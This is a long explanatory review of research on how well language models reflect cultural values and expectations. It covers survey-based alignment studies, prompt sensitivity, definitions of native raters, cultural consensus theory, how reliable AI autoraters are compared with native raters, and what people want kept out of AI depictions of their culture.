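Newer models may also be able to describe other countries more accurately than their default answers suggest, since the errors that Daryani and colleagues found did not grow with distance from the United States. The Western tilt could therefore persist when a prompt names no country, even as models' estimates of other countries improve.

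### Does it help to ask in the local language?

The 11-language study also tested whether the wording of a request could bring a model's answers closer to a country's. The researchers used all 24 of Hofstede's questions and 39 from the World Values Survey, and paired each language with a country, such as Turkish with Turkey. They gave each model every prompt 12 times, collecting 332,640 answers.

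The researchers first tried asking the questions without saying who should answer, but dropped these results from most of the analysis because the models kept switching between answering as a person and as an AI. GPT-4, for instance, sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need it.

The table shows how well the models' answers tracked real differences between countries under the other three kinds of prompt.

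| Prompt | Hofstede | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, answering as a human | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, answering as a person from the country | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, answering as a person from the country | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Naming the country helped more than switching the language did, and it worked best in English. But a model that underrated the importance of religion by the same amount in every country would still score 1 on this kind of correlation. Hofstede's published scores include undisclosed constants, so only relative positions can be compared, and researchers who use them can't avoid this problem.

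Much of the models' default pattern of answers also remained when the prompt named a country. When the models answered in English as an Indian person, their answers correlated 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.67 with those of Germans.

Liu and colleagues got better results by prompting in the local language. Using it instead of English raised the alignment score in more than 82 per cent of 240 comparisons, which covered eight models, ten countries and three ways of prompting. For China, writing the prompt in Chinese raised the models' average score from 0.812 to 0.837. Telling the models in English to answer as a Chinese person had almost the same effect, and doing both raised the average to 0.859.

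The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Liu and colleagues measured how close a model comes to one country, while the correlations in the table show whether it gets the differences between countries right. When *LLMs and Cultural Values* compared whole sets of answers country by country, its results were mixed too. For models answering as a person from the country, the local language did better than English for China (0.53 against 0.43), India (0.33 against 0.20) and Japan (0.80 against 0.74), but not for Germany (0.80 against 0.85) or Egypt (0.41 against 0.48). So writing in the local language does not always give users more local values.

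One reason is that the text available in a language may not reflect what its speakers think. The Economist article quoted by Why Evolution Is True describes a study in which Hannah Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and other models political questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured the government, compared with answers in English. A model answering in the language of a country with less free media may sound local because it repeats the state's view.

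A model's skill in a language doesn't guarantee that its answers will match the opinions of people who speak it. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) compared models' answers with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also matched people's opinions better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models and the OLMo models from the research institute AI2, better language skills did not consistently go with a better match.

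### Do the answers reflect a stable view?

All these comparisons assume that a model has something like an opinion to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that its answers may depend mostly on how researchers ask. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions and made changes that shouldn't matter, such as reversing the order of the answer options or having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. Reversing the options could therefore make a model's answers look like those of a different country.

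The researchers also tested preferences indirectly, by having models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking models for reasons before their rating significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach also significantly changed preferences on three. The change of role is less trivial than the researchers suggest, since an employer and an applicant may well want different things from a letter.

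In a third test, Khan and colleagues revisited a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o showed such a ranking when it had to favour one country or the other. When "no preference" was an option, it chose that every time. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the form of the question largely creates the answer. But the two results are consistent, because anyone with a very slight preference, or none, would also choose the neutral option if it were offered and pick a country if forced to. The test shows that researchers shouldn't read a forced choice as a strong conviction.

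People's survey answers also depend on the format, as the polls about the 2008 American election showed. The problem with models is that the format often shifts their answers by more than the differences between countries that researchers are trying to detect.

One remedy is to ask each question in many ways and average the answers. If a model tends to choose the first option, asking with the options in both orders should largely cancel this bias. Averaging works less well when a model gives one answer in numbers and another in words, because the average may be a view found in none of its answers. Researchers should therefore report how much the answers vary as well as their average.

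Another reply is that the conclusions can hold even if individual answers change. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, cut the number of worked examples in the prompt from five to three, and changed the percentages in those examples. Each model's scores for the different countries still had a correlation of at least 0.966 with its original scores. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the agreement comes from the countries and not the model. As with the models' errors in the nine-country study, both sets of scores use the same human answers.

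Repeating the same prompt is a weaker check. In the 11-language study, a model gave its most common answer 87 per cent of the time on average. This shows that chance has little effect on the answers, but it doesn't address Khan and colleagues' objection, which is about the wording.

Researchers can also skip the questionnaire and study what models write in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed the values in Claude's replies on four scales, one running from emotional warmth to rigour. This avoids artificial answer options, but no matching set of conversations shows how Brazilians or Koreans would have replied. Comparisons between languages also have to account for differences in what people ask about.

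Khan and colleagues don't consider survey methods fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers publish their plans before testing a model, so that nobody can choose the format with the most striking result. Their evidence is strongest against studies that rely on a single format and report small differences between countries. It is much weaker against a large gap that appears in several studies, such as the difference between how closely models match Germans and how closely they match Egyptians.

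### Beliefs and descriptions

Even a perfectly reliable values survey would not measure authenticity, because it records what people believe, not how they expect their culture to be described. For example, Dutch people's views on abortion don't show whether they expect a description of Dutch culture to mention windmills.

In the 11-language study, when the models answered in Dutch as a Dutch person, their World Values Survey answers had a correlation of 0.88 with those of real Dutch people, the closest match for any country with that kind of prompt. But when Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the ten models, answered a Hofstede question about the ideal job as a Dutch person, it described organising bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields, with an occasional stop for a craft beer. Many Dutch readers would probably think that a foreigner had written it. The analysis of values used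 only the number on the answer scale, so this description could not lower the score.

A model can also write relatable stories about a culture but match its people's survey answers poorly. A writer can likewise know what a family in Odisha would serve at a wedding and still be wrong about what the family thinks of divorce. The ten models matched Indian respondents poorly, with a correlation of 0.33 at best, yet Indian readers found Gemini 2.5 Pro's stories about their own regions quite relatable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of the ten, so the comparison is only suggestive.

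## Who speaks for a culture when its members disagree?

Researchers compare models with "Indians" or "Germans", but they don't agree on who belongs to these groups. Each study's rules for choosing participants determine whose expectations a model has to meet. Participants also disagree with each other, and most studies deal with this by averaging their answers.

### Who counts as native?

For the 13-country survey, van Liemt and colleagues accepted any adult who lived in the country and could answer in the survey's language. CulturalFrames, the study of images, was much stricter, requiring raters to come from the country by birth, nationality and childhood and, except for China, to still live there. BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge, used native speakers who came from the place and had lived there for more than half their lives. The study of Indian stories gave each annotator stories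 set in a place they knew well from lived experience.

The table applies the first three rules to four invented people, as if all three studies had covered Germany.

| Person | 13-country survey | CulturalFrames | BLEnD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, born and brought up in Berlin, has only a Turkish passport | Yes | No | Yes |
| Aged 32, came from Syria at 20, now a German citizen who speaks fluent German | Yes | No | No |
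| Aged 50, German citizen, born and brought up in Munich, moved to Toronto at 30 | No | No | Yes |
| Aged 25, born and brought up in Toronto by German parents, has a German passport | No | No | No |

The best rule depends on the question. The man from Syria could judge a description of a German workplace, and might notice habits that people brought up there take for granted, but he couldn't say what German children sing at nursery school. The woman in Toronto who left Munich 20 years ago could answer that, although some of what she remembers may be out of date. The emigrants' daughter, who may still think of German culture as hers, would not qualify under any rule in the table.

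Language requirements exclude people too. The survey used Arabic in the Emirates, so it missed residents who can't read Arabic, including many of the country's South Asian workers. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) quotes management studies that used even cruder rules, measuring a person's culture by passport or country of origin.

### What averaging hides

Suppose half of a country's people think a description of their culture should be 80 per cent about religion and 20 per cent about food, and the other half think the reverse. The average is 50 per cent each, which nobody wants. A model that splits its text evenly would have a cosine similarity of 1 with that average, while a model that wrote exactly what half the country wants would score 0.86.

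The even split may still be a sensible compromise, but it shouldn't count as a perfect match. Its similarity to each person's preference is 0.86, while the other model scores 1 with half the people and 0.47 with the rest. A model could also tell the user that people disagree, but that wouldn't raise either score.

The nine-country comparison pools answers in this way. Each respondent's answer seems to have counted towards one facet, so France's 36 per cent for architecture means that about 36 in every 100 French respondents gave an answer classed as architecture, not that a typical French person would devote a third of a description to buildings. The shares that van Liemt and colleagues published imply that two randomly chosen Japanese respondents would fall under the same facet 34 per cent of the time, the highest figure for the nine countries, and two Brazilians 17 per cent of the time,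 the lowest. Different answers needn't conflict, since someone who names a temple may also care about food, but the country's profile can't show whether they do.

Taras and colleagues combined 558 studies that used Hofstede's framework and found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values was between people in the same country. If values follow a bell curve and two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of country averages, a random person from the lower-scoring country would still score higher than a random person from the other country 36 per cent of the time.

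Some of this variation is probably error, because people misread questions or answer carelessly. Averaging helps remove these errors, but it also removes real differences.

### Testing for a shared culture

Before averaging, researchers could check whether a group has a shared set of answers at all. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) devised a method for this, cultural consensus theory, in *Culture as Consensus*. They designed it for an anthropologist who asks people about a subject such as local diseases without knowing the right answers or which people know them. The method relies on the idea that knowledgeable people tend to agree. Tennis players, for example, should agree with each other about the game more than non-players do.

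The theory assumes that one set of correct answers applies to everyone in the group. It also assumes that people answer independently, so any agreement comes from what they know or from lucky guesses. Finally, it treats all questions as equally difficult, so each person has a fixed probability of knowing any answer. Romney and colleagues call this probability the person's competence, *D*.

Suppose each question has *L* options, and people who don't know the answer pick one at random. Two people give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both guess and happen to pick the same option. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected match rate, *M*:

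*M* = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*

Rearranging this gives the product of their competences:

*D*₁*D*₂ = (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

If two people agree on 82 per cent of true-or-false questions, *L* is 2 and *M* is 0.82, so the product of their competences is 0.64. If they are equally competent, each has a competence of 0.8. But the researcher can't tell from one equation whether they are equal, so at least a third person is needed. Suppose the third person agrees with each of the first two on 74 per cent of the questions. Both of those products are then 0.48. The only competences that fit all three products are 0.8 for each of the first two people and 0.6 for the third.

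With more people, one set of competences rarely reproduces every pair's corrected match rate exactly, so researchers use factor analysis to find the set that fits best. They put the rates into a square table and break it down into separate patterns of agreement, called factors. Each factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. If everyone shares one set of answers, everyone's score on the first factor should be positive, and the first eigenvalue should be several times as large as the second. Researchers often require a ratio of at least three to one.

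Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 Californian students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five. Competences estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the correct answers. The method also gave the right answer to every question except one, which it missed because most students wrongly believed that the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

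To work out the answers, the method gives more weight to competent people. If someone with a competence of 0.8 says "true" and someone with 0.2 says "false", the probability that the answer is "true" is 86 per cent. This weighting makes sense for general knowledge. But when people disagree about what their culture is, "competence" measures only how closely a person agrees with the prevailing view, so the method gives dissenters less influence than a simple average would.

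Luck can also cause differences in measured competence, a problem that *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* examines. Even if everyone had a true competence of 0.8, estimates from a 40-question true-or-false test would typically be off by about 0.1 in either direction.

### What if there are several subcultures?

If a country contains two groups with different answers, a second factor should appear. The groups' sizes and how much they disagree determine whether the usual test detects it. The table shows what the formula predicts for true-or-false questions when everyone has a competence of 0.8, measured against their own group's answers. These examples are not from the paper.

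| Size of the two groups | Share of questions on which their answers differ | First eigenvalue divided by second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | Half | 1 |
| 50% and 50% | A quarter | 3 |
| 80% and 20% | Half | 4 |

In the first case, the country clearly fails the test, as it should. In the second, it just passes, although its two halves disagree on a quarter of the questions. In the third, it passes easily, and the minority's estimated competence is about zero. A researcher who looked only at the ratio could conclude that the country has one culture and that a fifth of its people know nothing about it.

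*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) offers another way to judge whether a single culture exists. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) describe consensus models that estimate several sets of answers and which set each person shares. A study of authenticity could use such a model to produce one standard for each group the model identifies, without deciding in advance whether region, religion or age matters most.

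The nine-country data can't be tested in this way. Consensus theory requires the same people to answer many questions, and each person here answered only one, an open question about what matters in their culture. Asking each respondent to rate the importance of, say, 40 foods, buildings and customs would make the test possible, but using a fixed list would again raise the problem of who writes it.

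### Do models agree too much?

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied consensus theory to language models. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, how someone from each of ten countries would answer 146 questions from the World Values Survey. They used six versions of each prompt, which gave 60 sets of answers per country. They then compared the estimated consensus among the models with the estimated consensus among real respondents. To measure how strongly the members of each group agreed, they also compared how much of the variation in answers the first factor explained.

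The table shows four of the 12 topics, averaged over the ten countries.

| Topic | Questions on which models and people had the same consensus answer | Variation explained among models, compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 84% | 17 points more |
| Religious values | 90% | 17 points more |
| Science and technology | 42% | 18 points more |
| Happiness and well-being | 40% | 17 points less |

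Pothugunta and Lalor compared language models' answers with people's, reporting results separately for five ethnically diverse countries and five less diverse ones. The models' answers agreed with each other more than people's did in 18 of the 24 comparisons. On corruption and religion, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people, but a stronger one. On science, their consensus often differed from people's. Pothugunta and Lalor warn of "algorithmic homogenization", in which models' answers obscure human diversity.

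The prompts could produce much of this extra agreement. The models had to say how "someone" from a country would answer, so a well-informed model should give the typical answer every time. Sixty experts on Greece describing how a typical Greek would answer would probably also agree more than 60 Greeks answering for themselves. The 60 sets of answers also came from only ten models, with the temperature at zero, so they were not independent in the way the theory assumes.

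The theory also suits some of these topics poorly. The happiness questions include whether the respondent's family has gone without food, medicine or a safe shelter. People answer these questions from their own circumstances, not from a shared belief, so there is no cultural consensus for a model to find. The comparison between topics is also uneven, because the science questions use a ten-point scale and the corruption questions use a four-point one. Two averages are less likely to round to the same number on a ten-point scale.

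A person who consistently answers against the main pattern gets a negative score on the first factor. Romney and colleagues treat negative scores as evidence that the model doesn't fit, but Pothugunta and Lalor's formula drops the minus sign, so a consistent dissenter could count as highly competent in the consensus they reject.

Despite these problems, the study addresses a useful question. A model that always gives the most common answer can look accurate on average while showing users none of the disagreement within a culture. To test this fairly, researchers would have to ask models to answer from the perspectives of many people who differ in age, region and religion, then compare the spread of those answers with the spread among a matching group of respondents.

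### Is disagreement noise?

Raters may disagree because some misread the question or weren't paying attention, or because people in the culture hold different views. Researchers who assume the disagreement comes from mistakes usually write clearer instructions, add raters and take a majority vote. This works well for simple mistakes. If each rater is right 80 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is right 90 per cent of the time, and a majority vote among five is right 94 per cent of the time.

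Taking a majority vote among raters is harmful if their disagreement is real, because adding raters makes a minority's objection less likely to appear in the results. Suppose 30 per cent of a culture's members would object to a passage. With three randomly chosen raters, a majority will object 22 per cent of the time, but with five, only 16 per cent. A researcher who thinks the disagreement is real should therefore report the share of raters who objected, and who they were.

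Agreement scores can't show which explanation is right. The image raters in CulturalFrames agreed only weakly, but some had noticed the same fault and differed only over how many marks to take off. By contrast, the Indian reader who objected to the Kashi Yatra ritual in a wedding story was probably describing a real difference between communities.

One way to tell careless errors from firm views is to ask people again, since only firm views should stay the same. Romney and colleagues describe a study by James Boster, who led Aguaruna people through gardens in Peru and asked them to name varieties of manioc, a root crop. Those who agreed most with the group also gave the most consistent answers when tested again, which suggests that the others were less sure of the names. If people had consistently given answers that differed from the group's, that would have pointed to a different naming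 system.

Researchers can also check whether disagreement follows a pattern. If raters from one region or religion tend to object to the same passages, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. This check requires a record of raters' backgrounds and several raters per passage, which the study of Indian stories didn't have.

### The anthropologists' objections

Many benchmarks, the standard tests of models, count one answer as correct for a whole culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examine a hand-picked set of benchmarks from an anthropological point of view. They identify six recurring problems and argue that most benchmarks treat culture as a set of facts or survey attitudes, whereas anthropologists see it as something people act out, argue over and change. The paper refers to 20 benchmarks, but its table lists 21, and the counts below use the table.

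| Problem | Benchmarks affected | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Online sources | 20 | Reddit, X and Wikipedia over-represent Western, urban and male users |
| Countries as cultures | 6 | One benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label |
| Annotators as representatives | 16 | A few people's answers stand for a whole group |
| Simplified morals | 7 | Rating scales replace judgements that depend on the situation |
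| Assumed consensus | 6 | The majority's view becomes the correct answer |
| Missing context | 4 | Questions leave out the history and setting that give a norm its meaning |

AlKhamissi and colleagues' counts are only a rough guide. Their table doesn't mark NormAd, a test of etiquette in 75 countries, as treating countries as cultures. They criticise two benchmarks in the text for lacking context, but the table doesn't mark either as having that problem. One of the 21, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models, not a cultural benchmark. They do not claim that their selection is representative, so the paper is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

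One proposal is for social scientists to help lead every stage of a benchmark's design, from defining the problem to interpreting the results. Members of the community would help choose the categories and check the scoring rules. Annotators could explain their answers, express doubt and disagree, and the benchmark would keep several accepted answers to disputed questions. It would also test models on realistic situations with competing norms instead of isolated quiz questions.

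Some of these proposals are easy to adopt, such as publishing every annotator's answer to a benchmark, with reasons. Others still leave open the question of who speaks for the culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues want communities to decide which disagreements matter, but the people who speak for a community in a workshop may be those who already have the most influence in it. A Dalit participant, from the bottom of the Indian caste system, might consider caste the most important disagreement in a description of an Indian wedding, while others in the room might prefer not to mention it.

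### Why researchers keep using countries

AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest keeping nationality as one layer of identity among several, alongside local, religious and migrant ties. Taras and colleagues go further, saying it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions or social classes than of countries. But their evidence concerns values, and doctors in Osaka and Milan may have similar attitudes to authority yet expect very different food at a wedding.

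Countries also shape culture directly, through schools, media, laws and public holidays. Taras and colleagues accept this, but note that some borders have little to do with culture. Britain, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for administrative convenience.

National averages can be useful even when people within each country differ widely. If 80 per cent of the variation is within countries, a random sample of 500 people still gives an average whose typical error is less than a tenth of the typical difference between countries. Researchers can therefore be fairly sure that one country's average is higher than another's, even though they can't predict what any one person thinks. It is a mistake to treat these averages as descriptions of a country's people.

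Country-level data also fits how people use chatbots. Someone who asks for a description of Japan is asking about the whole country, so the answer has to generalise. The data is less useful when a user asks about a wedding in Odisha or describes their own family.

National samples are often too small to split into groups. If 45 per cent of 500 people name a building, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. For a region with a quarter of the respondents, the margin is about 9 points, and for a minority with 5 per cent of them, about 20. To learn what a small group expects, researchers have to recruit extra members of it, then reduce their weight when calculating the national figure. With 300 people from the minority, the margin for that group would fall to about 6 points, and the study could report the group's expectations separately.

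## Can a model replace the native rater?

Recruiting hundreds of extra people from a minority, or several readers for every story, is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an autorater instead. For *CURE*, a test of how well models explain cultural norms, ten models wrote 40,000 explanations about up to 145 countries. At two minutes each, a person would need more than 1,300 hours to grade them, and nobody knows all those countries. An autorater can work in many languages and apply the same instructions to every text, but it is only useful if its scores resemble the ones people would give.

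### How researchers check an autorater

Researchers usually check an autorater by having people score a random sample of texts without seeing its scores, then comparing the two sets of scores. They also measure how well the people agree with each other, since an autorater can't be expected to closely match raters who disagree among themselves.

Correlation shows whether the autorater and the people put the texts in roughly the same order. Cohen's kappa measures how often they give the same score, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than expected by chance. A weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

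An autorater can rank answers in much the same order as a human grader but score them much higher. In their Igbo test, Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with one human grader on 1,238 answers, each scored from 0 to 2 on four criteria. On one criterion, the rank correlation was 0.88, but the two gave the same score only 22 per cent of the time. Gemini's average score was 1.56, about twice the person's 0.77.

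Gemini and the human rater agreed closely on language quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. Kappa was about 0.1 on the two criteria where the human gave almost no marks, averaging 0.05, while Gemini averaged more than 0.5. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also cites evidence that autoraters agree less with people about answers containing culturally specific details.

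### Four studies with conflicting results

The least favourable result comes from India. In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) had seven small open models rewrite American school maths problems for Indian readers. One model changed Billy, who sells DVDs on a Tuesday, to Rohan, who sells CDs at Diwali. Five people from different parts of India rated 350 of the new versions for cultural relevance on a scale from 0 to 5. Two of the seven models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, also acted as raters.

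The human raters' average scores ranged from 0.75 for the worst model to 2.68 for the best. The Llama autorater's averages ranged from 2.71 to 3.56, and the Mistral autorater's only from 3.17 to 3.35. The autoraters scored the best model about half a point too high and the worst at least two points too high, which hid most of the difference between the two models. Both autoraters ranked Mistral 7B first, while the human raters ranked it fourth.

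Sahoo and colleagues suspect that the autoraters gave too much credit for simply changing names. The autoraters' instructions may also have pushed scores up, because they included a sample reply that awarded 5 on every criterion. The human raters had worked examples that the autoraters lacked, and these showed a distinction that is hard to work out from the written scale alone. Replacing Gretchen with Ramesh in a problem about coins earned a 2, but replacing Harry with Rohan in one about sleep earned a 5, presumably because nothing else needed changing.

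The results for *CURE* were much better. GPT-5 graded the explanations, and three trained annotators graded 400 of them using the same rubrics. Correlations between GPT-5's scores and the annotators' ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. The scores differed sharply in 78 cases, most often over whether an explanation reflected the norm of a particular subgroup. In about a quarter of these cases, long answers had been mistaken for logical ones. Correcting for length raised the correlation for coherence from 0.75 to 0.81, though this may slightly overstate the improvement if the researchers tested the correction on the same answers they used to develop it.

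For CulturalFrames, the study of images from ten countries, Nayak and colleagues compared several automatic scores with native raters' judgments. On how well a picture matched its prompt, the best score came from UnifiedReward, a model trained on human preferences, and had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the raters. VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to score pictures and explain the scores, reached 0.30. Its explanations also differed from the raters', averaging 2.19 out of 5 for how well they matched in cases where at least two raters had explained a fault. Four language models gave these marks, so this figure also depends on autoraters, although the researchers checked 100 of the marks by hand.

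Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, studied cultural markers in model-written stories and news reports, such as Thanksgiving, coq au vin or an abacus. Thirty-nine native speakers of English, French and Chinese rated 178 markers from 1 to 7 for relevance to their own cultural context. Agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.376 between people and 0.280 between people and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people differed by 1.8 points on average, and a person and Claude by 2.1. Claude therefore agreed with people only a little less than they agreed with each other, but agreement between people was not very high.

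The table summarises the four studies. The statistics differ, so the figures are easier to compare within a row than between rows.

| Study | What people scored | Agreement between people | Autorater compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | Cultural relevance of maths problems | Kappa 0.21 to 0.59 | 0.5 to 2.5 points too high |
| *CURE* | Explanations of norms | Krippendorff's alpha 0.65 to 0.79 | Correlation 0.72 to 0.81 |
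| Nayak and colleagues | How well pictures matched prompts | Correlation 0.38 | Correlation 0.31 at best |
| Feng and colleagues | Relevance of cultural markers | Weighted kappa 0.38 | Weighted kappa 0.28 |

### Who supplies the cultural knowledge?

The autoraters in both DIWALI and CURE had rubrics, so having one can't explain these differences. But some of CURE's rubrics also supplied the cultural knowledge. For these, GPT-5 received the norm in writing and checked whether the explanation included all its essential parts. This task is closer to reading comprehension than to cultural judgement. The autoraters in DIWALI had no such reference, and had to judge whether selling CDs had any meaningful connection with Diwali.

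In *The Culture Within* (2026), two autoraters checked whether answers followed a documented norm, and agreed with human annotators at kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. When they disagreed, the autoraters were usually stricter. By contrast, when Nayak and colleagues gave VIEScore the guidelines they had written for their raters, its correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. Those guidelines explained what to look for in general, but not what belongs at, for example, a Polish christening or an Iranian dinner.

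The human raters also had different roles. CURE's three annotators can't be native to 145 countries, so its result shows that GPT-5 applies a rubric much as trained people do. People from those countries might still reject the written norm. The raters of markers and pictures drew on their own sense of their culture, which is harder to imitate and varies more from person to person.

Autoraters perform worst when the criteria are unstated. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh checked 1,050 long answers for cultural and linguistic errors. One answer described the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. No autorater, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, caught more than 48 per cent of the errors people found.

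The six best autoraters caught 36 to 72 per cent of language mistakes, but only 19 to 31 per cent of cases where essential cultural context was missing. These figures also include errors first spotted by models. Giving one of the autoraters, Gemma 4 31B, definitions and examples of each type of error raised its overall catch rate from 34 to 39 per cent, but also led to more false alarms.

### Does disagreement between people set the limit?

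An autorater could agree with people better than they agree with each other. Each person's rating combines a view shared with other raters and some personal quirks. When two people are compared, both sets of quirks lower their agreement. If an autorater reproduced only the shared view, only the person's quirks would lower its agreement with them. Researchers often treat the agreement between two people as the most an autorater could achieve, which underestimates the real limit. On CulturalFrames, where people reached a correlation of 0.38, an autorater at 0.31 is therefore further from the maximum than those two figures suggest.

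If raters' quirks are independent, the highest possible correlation with one rater is roughly the square root of the correlation between raters. For the pictures, that is √0.38, or about 0.62. With the average of three raters, the limit rises to about 0.80. The best automatic scores therefore reached at most half of these limits. This calculation assumes one shared view, so it doesn't apply to a country where people of different regions or religions expect different things.

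An autorater's task is harder when people disagree. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked 60 people in 12 countries whether an AI system in short invented exchanges was, for example, stereotyping someone. Autoraters matched the majority best in the countries where people agreed most with each other, such as Nigeria. The best autorater had a weighted kappa of 0.63, perhaps partly because each possible answer came with a ready-made reason.

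But disagreement can't explain every failure. Ochieng and colleagues had five autoraters score the diabetes stories on the same 0-to-100 scale that people from five African communities had used to judge them. The middle column below shows the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly.

| Community | Agreement between people | Correlation between autoraters and people |
|---|---|---|
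| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

Luo and Xhosa raters agreed among themselves about equally well, but the autoraters matched the Luo scores closely and the Xhosa scores hardly at all. Xichangana raters gave their stories an average score of 24.5, and the autoraters scored them 35 to 45 points higher. Two of the autoraters scored the Kikuyu stories about 15 points too low. Testing an autorater only on Luo stories would not have revealed these errors.

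### Which people should it match?

A model that agreed perfectly with one group could still agree poorly with another. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared how five American and five Chinese raters judged 626 generated pictures of food, clothing and buildings. Many pictures showed things the two groups were likely to see differently. Convenience-store food, for example, suggests low quality in the United States but fresh, reliable meals in mainland China. Raters within each group agreed well, but the correlation between the groups was −0.12.

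On a five-point scale, six autoraters' scores differed from the American raters' by an average of 1.37 points and from the Chinese raters' by 1.03. Much of this gap arose because the models were lenient and rarely gave a 1 or a 2. When the two groups disagreed about a picture, the models' scores were therefore closer to those of the more generous group, which in this collection was usually the Chinese one. Instructing the models to answer as an American reduced the gap but did not remove it.

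### When the autorater has the same blind spots

An autorater is especially likely to miss a mistake that it would make itself. Suppose a model writes a story in which pakhala is served at a wedding in Odisha, because its training data contained almost nothing about what people there avoid at weddings. A second model trained on much the same web text probably has the same gap and would pass the story. A majority vote among three autoraters helps only if their gaps differ.

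The problem gets worse if developers train a model on the scores. Suppose each of a model's stories has ten faults and the autorater can detect five. If they train the model until its stories get perfect scores, native readers could still find five faults in each. Lee and colleagues warn that an autorater's cultural lean can pass into later models in this way.

A model that shares the writing model's blind spots doesn't necessarily favour its own work. Llama 3.1 8B ranked its own maths problems fourth out of seven, although the Indian raters ranked them first. Models might also notice some of their own mistakes when reading, since those in the study of Indian stories could usually answer direct questions about details they had got wrong. But the low catch rates in *JuICE* suggest that they often don't notice unless someone points to the right detail.

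The JuICE data could also help measure the circularity. The answers came from Gemini, GPT and Qwen models, and the autoraters included models from the same three families. If Gemini detected a smaller share of the confirmed errors in Gemini's answers than in the other models' answers, even among errors of the same type, that would be evidence of a shared blind spot.

### Where automation is defensible

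Deciding what a passage is about takes less cultural knowledge than deciding whether it is right. In *JuICE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted errors into categories after people had confirmed and explained them. Its agreement with human sorters had a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.59 between people. Feng and colleagues had a model identify the gender of each story's main character, and it agreed with people as well as they agreed with each other.

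Sorting text into facets is a similar task, because recognising that yakisoba is food takes no inside knowledge of Japan. Researchers still need to check each language separately and look for labels that the autorater missed, which the check in the nine-country study could not do.

For harder judgements, an autorater can supplement a small human sample. Researchers have people score some texts chosen at random, estimate how the autorater's scores relate to the human scores, and use that estimate to adjust the autorater's average over the full set. This can correct even a large bias in the average, but not errors in individual scores.

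How much work a model saves depends on how closely its scores correlate with those of native raters. At a correlation of 0.88, typical of the Luo stories, a suitable adjustment could make the estimate as precise as one from more than four times as many human scores. At 0.3, close to most of the Xhosa results, it would help only as much as adding about 10 per cent more human scores, so researchers would still need nearly as many native raters.

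## Should models match these expectations, and can they?

Some people don't want models to describe certain parts of their culture at all, even well. In the 13-country survey, van Liemt and colleagues asked respondents whether any aspects of their culture should never be represented in generative AI tools. The researchers call these limits redlines.

### What people want left out

The table gives the answers as percentages, with one example from each country of what a respondent wanted excluded.

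| Country | Yes | No | Not sure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 28 | 40 | 32 | Samba or Carnival shown commercially and out of context |
| Cameroon | 43 | 34 | 23 | Language, ancestral libations |
| France | 29 | 37 | 34 | The church, religion |
| Germany | 33 | 37 | 30 | Any people at all, because of fake images |
| India | 39 | 39 | 21 | Stereotypes of the country |
| Indonesia | 35 | 43 | 22 | Massacres, songs about dark parts of history |
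| Italy | 41 | 32 | 28 | One's own identity |
| Japan | 35 | 30 | 35 | Relationships involving specific people |
| Mexico | 23 | 41 | 36 | Traditions and language |
| Nigeria | 34 | 45 | 22 | Prayers |
| South Korea | 28 | 43 | 29 | Anything that might damage human dignity |
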